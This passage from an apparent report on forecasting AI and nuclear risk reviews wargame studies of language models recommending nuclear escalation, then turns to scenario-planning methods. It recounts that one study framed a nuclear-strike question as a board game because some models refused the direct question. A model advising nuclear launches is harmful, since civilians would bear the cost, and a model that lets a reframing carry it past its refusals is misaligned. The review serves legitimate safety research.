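The scoring matters even more. Each turn, a side gained territory in proportion to how far its action was above its opponent's on the ladder, and a lead of five points won the game outright. A side lost some of its forces in a nuclear war, but the score did not count dead civilians. A concession always gave up ground to an opponent who stayed higher on the ladder, so a player trying to win had no reason to make one, though Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

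### The same model under different rules

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested language models without a score or an opponent. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, eight models advised a real country and chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Each model answered every prompt five times with the options in random order, which gave about 380,000 answers across the whole benchmark.

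Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were far more common, and threats and use together ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. This combined rate averaged 31 percent when the models advised North Korea and about 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of the variation between countries may reflect real doctrine, since models advising China often mentioned its no-first-use policy.

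All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Part of the gap between 2 percent and 95 percent comes from counting decisions in one case and games in the other. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include at least one nuclear use. The unit also makes a large difference in Payne's own data. He counts 28 moves at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made such a move on the last turn of all 21 games, the total would be 70 out of about 650 moves, or 11 percent.

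In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) instead made launching the best move. A model advises a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest for a resource. The opponent has no nuclear weapons and can't retaliate, and a launch wins at once. The model is told to win, and the prompt doesn't mention civilians or morality. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. He ran each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a launch.

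| Model | Already winning: English / Japanese | Tied: English / Japanese | Losing badly: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% / 0% | 93% / 17% | 97% / 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 90% / 43% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% / 13% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 97% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 100% |

The language of the model's reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the English prompt for the country already winning, it launched 93 percent of the time if told to reason in English and 37 percent if told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese text about nuclear weapons describes more of the human suffering, but he could not examine the training data. Another limitation is that another Claude model translated the prompts into Japanese, though the effect also appeared in Gemini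 Pro 3.1.

With no instruction about reasoning, Sonnet launched in 40 percent of runs on that English prompt. Adding one sentence that told it to do all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 percent, although the crisis was the same.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. In Payne's games, it rarely reached nuclear use when there was no deadline but did so in every game with one. It chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, and launched in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs. Its behaviour depends so much on the rules that none of these figures is a general measure of how aggressive it is.

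### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson reached a similar view from their own games. Their AI players, running two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, apart from some demonstration explosions, and avoided it again when one side received new tactical weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

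With only a few runs of each version, they don't claim to have shown that goals cause escalation. Panda and Reddie think the training text causes it, because published work on strategy covers threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it. Both explanations could be true, since a model may have learned mostly coercive strategy and apply it only when told to win.

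League and Dawson propose a test that would take a few hundred runs. Researchers would fix one model and one crisis, then vary whether the players choose actions from a menu and whether they receive a goal. If the model stopped escalating when it had no goal, the earlier studies would mainly have measured the effects of their own rules. The same game also needs human players. If experienced officials playing under Payne's rules used nuclear weapons in nine games out of ten, his result would be weak evidence about AI in particular.

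More runs of one model can't replace that comparison, because they don't remove the model's bias. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a butcher who weighs the same steak a hundred times with a thumb on the scale and gets a precise answer that is still too high.

### How a flawed adviser could matter

None of these objections shows that language models are safe advisers. Payne told Axios that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Those strategists may be prone to the automation bias that affected experienced radiologists.

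A simple model shows how much the choice of adviser could matter. Suppose officials left to themselves would choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 5 percent of severe crises, and would adopt the software's recommendation 30 percent of the time:

rate with advice = 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × the model's rate

With ERNIE's 8 percent, the rate is 5.9 percent. With GLM's 23 percent, it is 10.4 percent, about twice the rate for officials deciding alone. A model more cautious than the officials would lower the rate. The 5 and 30 percent are invented, but an experiment with and without an adviser could measure both.

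Instability also creates a problem that the formula leaves out. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five on a question, an official who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. Someone who already favours the threat could keep asking until the model recommends it, then show colleagues only that answer.

### Models as analysts of escalation

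Peters, the Heritage Foundation analyst who proposed AI models of Chinese leaders, mentions the 95 percent figure in the same article but still wants the Pentagon to use language models to study escalation. Besides the conventional strike on Hainan, he imagines a case in which China uses a nuclear weapon first and the president orders a nuclear response that would not widen the war. The commander would give the model several strike options and ask which was most likely to end the conflict and which was most likely to provoke a full-scale response.

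The best argument for using AI simulations is that the commander has to guess anyway, and software can work through far more possibilities than a staff can. Payne also sees simulation as a powerful tool, provided that researchers first establish where models reason like people and where they don't. So far the evidence is discouraging. The AI that played Russia against the NATO attachés was too rational, while a leader who has just used a nuclear weapon may be far from rational. League and Dawson found that in their Napoleonic games France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, which suggests that the model was repeating history instead of reasoning about the situation. A test on past crises would have the same weakness, because their outcomes may be in the model's training data.

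Any percentage the commander received would therefore describe the model's behavior, and the next run might give a different one. Models look more useful for finding reactions that the staff has overlooked. The AI council in the Taiwan game, for example, raised matters that the human council set aside. *Snow Globe* (2025) reports that software that joined people in open-ended wargames contributed usefully to their discussions. Panda and Reddie propose that models suggest enemy responses, search discussion transcripts for patterns and draft scenario material, while people make the decisions.

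### Checks for any such study

A forecaster who meets a striking result from a wargame can test it with these questions:

- Do the rules reward escalation? If launching is the way to win, a high launch rate shows mainly that the player understood the rules.
- What does the headline count? A share of games will be much higher than a share of decisions, and a count of nuclear use may include threats or accidents.
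- Did people with relevant experience play the same game under the same conditions?
- How often did the researchers repeat each version, and did the answers agree? With a menu, they should also shuffle the options.
- Did they change the wording, the language and the country? A result that survives all three says more about the model.
- Could players reject the menu? When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19 percent of the time.
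- Which version of the model did they test, and with what instructions and documents? A military system built on the same model may behave differently, so its owner should repeat the test on the finished system.
- Does the study compare the same crisis with and without AI? If so, a forecaster can use the ratio between the two.

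## Building scenarios when probabilities cannot be trusted

A wargame can show how one crisis might unfold, but someone planning a nuclear force or a treaty for the 2040s also has to consider the kind of world the crisis would happen in. Nobody can give such a world a reliable probability, so planners write several scenarios, each a coherent account of one possible future, and check whether a plan depends on a particular one coming true.

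### When to stop forecasting

*Strategic Foresight* (Kohler, 2021), a review of methods for the Swiss civil protection authorities, describes five levels of uncertainty. At level 1, the future is clear enough for a single estimate. At level 2, analysts can attach probabilities to several outcomes. At level 3 they can only rank the outcomes, at level 4 they can list them but not rank them, and at level 5 they don't know what the outcomes are.

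Questions about AI in nuclear command fall at every level. Engineers can measure a radar's false alarms in peacetime, and a panel can estimate the chance that a neural network in American NC3 becomes public by 2038. How AI would affect a war after the first nuclear explosion is a level 4 question at best, as the range of answers in the Carnegie workshops suggests. Favaro and Kutchesfahani (2021) point out in *We can’t prevent tomorrow’s nuclear wars unless we imagine them today* that growing complexity and new actors have made it harder to extrapolate from the past, so old data help less and less with such questions.

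Planners can decide whether to switch to scenarios by checking whether their decision would change between the highest and lowest estimates from a sensible panel. The middle half of the experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 between 1 and 18.5 percent. A cheap hotline is worth having at either figure, so the disagreement doesn't affect that decision. If a plan is sensible at 1 percent but reckless at 18.5, averaging the estimates won't help, and the planner should look for another plan that is tolerable at both.

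Forecasters who switch to scenarios can later return to probabilities. According to Kohler, writing scenarios moves a problem from level 5 to level 4, ranking them moves it to level 3, and attaching probabilities moves it to level 2.

### Scanning for early signs

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change. Analysts count scientific papers on a subject, read patents, follow investment and watch what people on the fringes of a field are doing. The search has to extend beyond the technology being forecast. Kohler gives the example of gyroscopic sensors, which cost about $10,000 in the 1990s and now cost less than $1, largely because smartphone makers needed them. The price drop made small drones cheap, and an analyst who watched only aircraft companies would have missed it.

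Someone scanning for threats to mobile missiles should therefore follow the price of commercial radar satellites, and someone scanning for AI in warning centres should follow the software that air-defence units buy. Scanning should start early because of the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can steer a technology most easily when it is new, but that is also when its effects are hardest to predict.

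A scan produces far more signs than anyone can pursue. It helps to record each one with a date and a note of what would confirm it, and to drop any still unconfirmed after a couple of years.

### The Hamburg study

Structured scoring lets forecasters compare a long list of technologies. The best example for strategic stability is *Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022), from the University of Hamburg's peace research institute. In autumn 2021, 30 experts each scored at least five of twelve emerging technologies for the study. All of them worked in Western Europe or North America and had at least five years' experience.

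The experts answered 54 questions about each technology. They first rated how mature it was in the United States, Russia and China, and how mature it would be in 2030 and 2040, on a nine-point scale from basic research to proven use. They then scored its possible effects on arms-race stability, crisis stability and humanitarian principles from 0 to 5. The questions on crisis stability covered a disarming first strike, damage or improvements to NC3, the quality of information and the time to decide. Most questions came in pairs, so an expert could say, for example, that a technology might both lengthen and shorten decision time.

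The panel expected all twelve technologies to be usable on the battlefield in all three countries by 2040, and expected each to weaken at least one of the three things it scored. It expected six to weaken all three: anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and AI for weapons, cyber operations and information warfare. Anti-satellite weapons and AI information warfare were among the worst for crisis stability. AI for command and intelligence was the most neutral of the twelve. On balance, the panel thought it would strengthen both kinds of stability, because clearer information makes a crisis less likely to escalate by mistake.

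Favaro and colleagues also used an algorithm that groups items with similar scores. It grouped AI information warfare with anti-satellite, hypersonic and directed-energy weapons, although they have almost nothing in common technically. An agreement that protects a function, such as a ban on interfering with warning satellites, might therefore achieve more than separate treaties on each weapon.

The study collected about 8,000 scores, and a full set for one technology has 48, which implies roughly 14 experts per technology, fewer than the size of the panel suggests. The researchers acknowledge that the experts may have expected every technology to be ready by 2040 because the questionnaire stopped there. The questionnaire probably also made the results more pessimistic by asking how much a technology would help a disarming strike but not how much it would help forces survive one, although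 AI can generate decoys as well as find launchers. Past technology forecasts have been less accurate for information processing than for physical hardware, so the AI scores deserve the least trust.

Events since the survey have supported part of the panel's assessment. The clearest confirmation came in May 2025, when a forged recording of a Pakistani nuclear alert spread during the conflict with India, the kind of harm the panel feared from AI information warfare. The survey's questions on stability covered only the American rivalries with Russia and China, not the one between India and Pakistan. Its questions about existing arms control agreements between the United States and Russia lost most of their relevance when New START expired in February 2026.

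The favourable view of AI for command and intelligence now looks weaker. Chinese military researchers fear that American AI will find China's missiles, but the panel had no members based in China. The study's categories may have hidden this danger, because they put intelligence analysis under command and intelligence but targeting support under weapons, and the Maven system that American forces used in Iran does both.

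### Two drivers, four futures

A score describes one technology at a time. To see how several changes combine, planners often use a scenario matrix. They pick two forces that are important and uncertain, give each two opposite values, and write a story for each of the four combinations.

Herman Kahn used scenarios to think about nuclear war because there was no experience to learn from. Shell adopted the method in the 1970s, when its executive Pierre Wack wanted colleagues to question their belief that Middle Eastern oil would always be available. Favaro and Kutchesfahani write that companies and some governments kept using such methods after the Cold War, while nuclear policymakers largely dropped them.

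Scoblic (2023), in *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable*, revived the matrix for forecasting nuclear dangers. He surveyed 50 nuclear specialists, then had 20 of them imagine nuclear dangers to the United States in 2043. He combined the survey answers with the participants' suggestions to choose two drivers, American political polarisation and whether climate change would lead countries to cooperate or fight. Neither concerns weapons, and he concluded from the finished stories that nuclear experts should follow developments outside their field. In one story, Gulf states that depend on energy-intensive desalination buy Chinese nuclear reactors, and water shortages eventually push the region towards nuclear war.

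The matrix closest to AI and nuclear command is in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, written for a workshop of more than 60 officials, technical experts and civil society representatives in Washington on 10 April 2025. The matrix's two uncertainties are how far states will put AI into NC3 and what international rules will govern it.

| Future | AI in NC3 | Rules | What the world looks like |
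|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Extensive | Strong | All nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea sign a declaration; AI may not alter or recommend nuclear targets |
| AI Arms Race | Extensive | None | Software updates nuclear target lists in real time, and people supervise it mostly in name |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Support work only | Moderate | Governments keep old hardware and human procedures but worry that AI is creeping in |
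| Asymmetric Instability | Uneven | Weak | The United States and China hold back; Russia, Pakistan and North Korea automate warning and even target selection |

Participants discussed what each future would mean for warning, targeting and advice to leaders. They also listed the eight to ten decisions or events that would have to happen by 2030 for each one to emerge. The organisers asked them not to "fight the scenario", which keeps discussion moving but means nobody tests whether the scenario is plausible.

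The fourth future doesn't fit the matrix. Weak rules and little AI should have produced a world where no state had adopted much, but the designers wrote one in which some states adopt AI and others don't. Their version is more useful, and it shows that "how far states adopt AI" was several uncertainties, one for each state. Both stable futures assume that governments show restraint after AI errors nearly cause a disaster. A planner should ask what could produce the same restraint without the near miss.

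As of December 2026, none of the four scenarios has clearly arrived. Russia's vote against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command fits Asymmetric Instability, but there is too little public evidence to say that Russia has automated more than others. The Stability Zone would need a declaration by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. Three of them signed the Shenzhen declaration, but it doesn't mention AI.

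### UNIDIR's seventy-three factors

A matrix is easy to remember because it leaves out most details. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) used a more thorough method to build scenarios set in 2045, the UN's centenary. Grand-Clément's *International Security in 2045* documents each step so that others can reuse the material.

A core group of 15 experts, with seven others helping at times, began with 73 factors that might shape international security, from military spending to migration. They scored how strongly each factor influenced every other one, from 0 to 3, for more than 5,000 pairs. In over 2,200 of them, one expert saw no influence and another saw a strong one. The group discussed the 14 most divisive pairs in a workshop, and the project team settled most of the rest. Software then identified the most influential factors, and the team and the experts cut the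 list to 20.

For each of the 20 factors, the team wrote up to five alternative ways it could develop, without assigning probabilities. Even with four alternatives each, 20 factors can combine in about a trillion ways (4²⁰), so the experts scored how consistent each pair of alternatives was, from 1 (inconsistent) to 5 (highly consistent). The software searched for consistent combinations that differed from one another, and the team wrote five of them up as stories. In one, governments agree on new rules for emerging technologies but still build weapons with them, a future that a matrix with rules and weapons as opposites would leave out.

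The method took each expert about 28 hours over seven months. Disputed scores made up about two-fifths of the total, and a small team had to settle most of them, so the output is less mechanical than it looks. Grand-Clément suspects that health systems made the final 20 because the experts were working at the end of the pandemic. "Access to nuclear weapons technology" was on the long list but not the final one. The scenarios can therefore give a nuclear planner a background, but the planner would have to add the nuclear forces.

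### Working backwards from a goal

Analysts can use matrices and consistency scores to explore what might happen, and backcasting to start from a desired future and work out what would have to happen first. Favaro and Kutchesfahani suggest backcasting questions such as what success would look like, what would need to change, and which past successes and failures offer lessons.

Suppose the goal is that by 2035 the United States and China can each check that people control the other's nuclear launches. Engineers from both countries would have to test a method for checking this on a mock command post by about 2032. The two governments would first have to agree, by about 2029, on which functions people must perform, and to do that they would have to start talks on one function by 2027. The incident channel they are developing could host those talks, so the first step is possible. If the talks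 have not started by the end of 2027, the 2035 goal is probably out of reach.

Backcasting works only among people who want the same future. The United States, Russia and China don't agree on what strategic stability covers, so a plan worked back from one country's goal may look hostile to another.

### One policy in four futures

Whether it would be wise in 2035 for the United States and China both to promise not to launch on warning depends on how exposed retaliatory forces become and whether governments can verify human control over each other's launches. Nobody can forecast either of these well today.

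In an invented example, China has 100 mobile launchers and needs ten to survive an attack. A first strike destroys 70 percent of them if they stay well hidden and 97 percent if AI exposes them. American submarines make waiting easier for Washington, so China is the harder test.

| Future in 2035 | Launchers that survive if China waits | What the promise achieves | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden forces, verifiable control | 30 | Both sides wait, and each can trust the other more | Yes |
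| Hidden forces, unverifiable control | 30 | Each side avoids its own mistaken launches but can't rely on the other's restraint | Yes |
| Exposed forces, verifiable control | 3 | China could confirm that people decide in Washington, but would lose its deterrent by waiting | No |
| Exposed forces, unverifiable control | 3 | China would expect to lose its deterrent and would suspect American software of being ready to fire | No |

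A planner who thought the hidden futures were 80 percent likely might recommend the promise for its average result, even though it fails badly in the other two futures. But no one has good grounds for the 80 percent estimate. Planning for acceptable results means changing the policy until it gives them in every future, even if it is no longer the best choice in any one of them.

The United States could also promise not to deploy missiles that accept new targets in flight, and China could check this without inspecting software. If that promise cut China's losses in the exposed futures from 97 to 88 percent, 12 launchers would survive and the policy would pass in all four futures. The margin is thin, because the policy fails if losses exceed 90 percent. Finding that threshold is more useful than naming the futures because it gives the planner something to monitor.

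Signposts are observable events that show which future is approaching. These would suit the example:

| Signpost | Deadline | What settles it | Future it points towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States tests a long-range missile that accepts a new target in flight | 31 December 2028 | Pentagon statement or budget document | Exposed forces |
| A company sells radar images of any place on Earth at least every ten minutes | 31 December 2028 | The company's published terms | Exposed forces |
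| The United States and China publish a joint list of launch functions that people must perform | 31 December 2029 | The joint text | Verifiable control |
| Engineers from both countries test a way to check human control | 31 December 2032 | Statements by both governments | Verifiable control |
| Either government withdraws its commitment to human control | 31 December 2032 | Official statement | Unverifiable control |

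### Turning signposts into forecasts

A signpost becomes a forecasting question once it has a deadline and a source to settle it. A panel can then answer it and be scored. The answers also show what the panel believes about the scenarios.

Suppose the panel thinks the missile test has a 60 percent chance if forces are becoming exposed and 10 percent if they are not. It also gives the test a 20 percent chance overall. If w is the probability of the exposed future, then:

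0.6w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.2

This makes w 20 percent, although nobody asked the panel to estimate it. The organiser can check that figure with a second signpost. If the panel gives the radar service an 80 percent chance in the exposed future, 40 percent in the hidden one and 64 percent overall, w is 60 percent. The panel's answers then contradict each other, and the organiser should ask why before using either value of w.

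Whether an event occurs by its deadline changes the estimate. If the probability of exposed forces starts at 20 percent, a missile test would raise it to 60 percent, and no test by the end of 2028 would lower it to 10 percent. A planner who refuses to start from any probability can still use the ratio, since the test is six times as likely if forces are exposed as if they are not. An event that is about equally likely in every future, such as a new pledge of human control, is nearly useless as a signpost.

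The lists of events from the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop would be a good source of forecasting questions. An organiser could delete any event that appears in more than one future and turn the rest into questions. For the Stability Zone, one question might be whether at least seven nuclear-armed states will sign the same text on AI in nuclear command by the end of 2030. Secrecy remains a problem, as it was for the 2022 questions on neural networks, so the best signposts are events that are hard to hide.

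### Whether scenarios improve decisions

The evidence that scenarios help is weak. The usual example, Shell's experience, is one company's account of its own success. Singapore's government has used foresight for more than 40 years, but nobody can observe how the country would have fared without it. Kohler notes that the success of methods such as scenario planning is hard to assess systematically, whereas weather forecasts have measurably improved.

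Participants in Scoblic's workshop gave its usefulness a median rating of 4 out of 5, but few said they had changed their opinions about future nuclear dangers. One who reported little change also wrote, "We considered ideas I had never brought to mind". That is a real but modest benefit, and the participants had volunteered.

There is better evidence that scenarios do harm when people treat them as forecasts. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a break in relations would follow. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. Tetlock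 found a related effect in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When experts worked through detailed scenarios, their probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to well over 100 percent, and the flexible thinkers who normally forecast best were the most affected.

Stories about AI and nuclear war are especially likely to seem more probable than they are. *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) describes an imagined "flash war" over Taiwan in 2030. A patrol boat sinks a Chinese sea drone at 6.30 a.m., AI advisers on both sides classify each other's moves as threats, and by 7.55 the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike. Each step follows naturally from the one before, but if the story needs seven steps after the sinking and each has an even chance of following the last, the chance of reaching the end is 1 in 128.

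Johnson states his assumptions, which many scenario writers do not, including that both countries have put AI advisers into their nuclear command. His story can't be evidence that low-level conflict between nuclear powers can escalate out of control, though he uses it that way, because he chose the ending. He also concedes that the method relies on hypotheses nobody can falsify. The method is more useful for finding where to intervene. In his scenario, the White House sends a bomber through the strait five minutes after its software recommends a show of force, and a rule requiring an hour's delay would have interrupted the escalation.

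Shared assumptions are harder to detect than unlikely details because nobody in the group disputes them. Scoblic's participants struggled to imagine how American politics could become less polarised. Johnson warns of groupthink and notes that many stories of war between the United States and China repeat Washington's own view of China. To counter this, a second group from another country can write its own scenarios using the same drivers. Where the two sets differ, at least one group has assumed something it didn't state.

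Scenarios also cannot be scored the way forecasts can. One of Scoblic's stories, published in November 2023, has Donald Trump winning the 2024 election and Russia capturing Kyiv in mid-2025. Trump won, but Russia did not capture Kyiv. These outcomes don't show whether the scenario was good or bad, because it was not presented as a prediction. Signposts are the only part of a scenario that can be scored, which is a strong reason to include them.

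### Futures written by AI

Generative AI could let a planner produce a hundred scenarios in an afternoon instead of five in seven months. This could be dangerous in a nuclear crisis, according to a 2026 argument about "synthetic foresight". Forecasting estimates how likely something is, while foresight explores what is possible. An AI system can blur the two by presenting an imagined future with a percentage, a map and projected missile tracks, so that leaders treat it as a prediction.

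The argument is that this could distort a leader's sense of risk in three ways. Staff who repeatedly see the same nuclear scenario may come to regard it as normal and write it into their plans. Software may label an ambiguous act as hostile. In 2025, for example, Iran answered American strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar in a way meant to avoid casualties, and a system that recorded only the attack would have missed the restraint. Finally, each side's software may react to moves that the other side's software prompted. In a fictional example, an American system puts the chance of a Chinese strike at 82 percent, and the United States disperses its aircraft. China takes this as preparation for an attack and moves its missiles, which raises the American estimate to 95 percent.

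The third danger is treating an enemy's reaction to one's own moves as evidence that it plans to attack. Suppose the chance of a Chinese attack is 10 percent before China disperses its missiles. Normally, dispersal is five times as likely if an attack is coming, so the chance rises to 36 percent. But if the United States has just dispersed its own forces, China would probably respond in kind even if it planned no attack. Dispersal might then be only 1.2 times as likely before an attack, which raises the chance to just 12 percent. Software that left out the American dispersal would estimate three times the true risk. Human analysts make the same mistake, but engineers can test software for it by comparing its estimates for the same Chinese dispersal with and without an earlier American one.

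The rest of the argument is plausible but mostly untested. It relies partly on wargames in which language models escalated, and the models' behaviour depends heavily on the rules of the game. In a 2024 simulation of a Taiwan crisis at the Carnegie Endowment, leaders slowed down to examine the reasoning behind AI recommendations instead of trusting them blindly. Some scholars also think a detached machine could help leaders see a crisis from the other side and find ways out of it. A system told to write only escalating scenarios will frighten people, but telling it to include ways a crisis could end peacefully might calm them.

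An experiment could measure how much AI-written scenarios distort officials' probability estimates. Researchers would give two groups of officials the same crisis file, add AI-written scenarios to one group's copy, and ask both groups for the chance of an attack. If the scenarios contained no new facts, any difference between the groups' estimates would be distortion. Until someone runs this experiment, a sensible precaution is to leave percentages out of AI-written scenarios and have forecasters who haven't read them estimate the probabilities.
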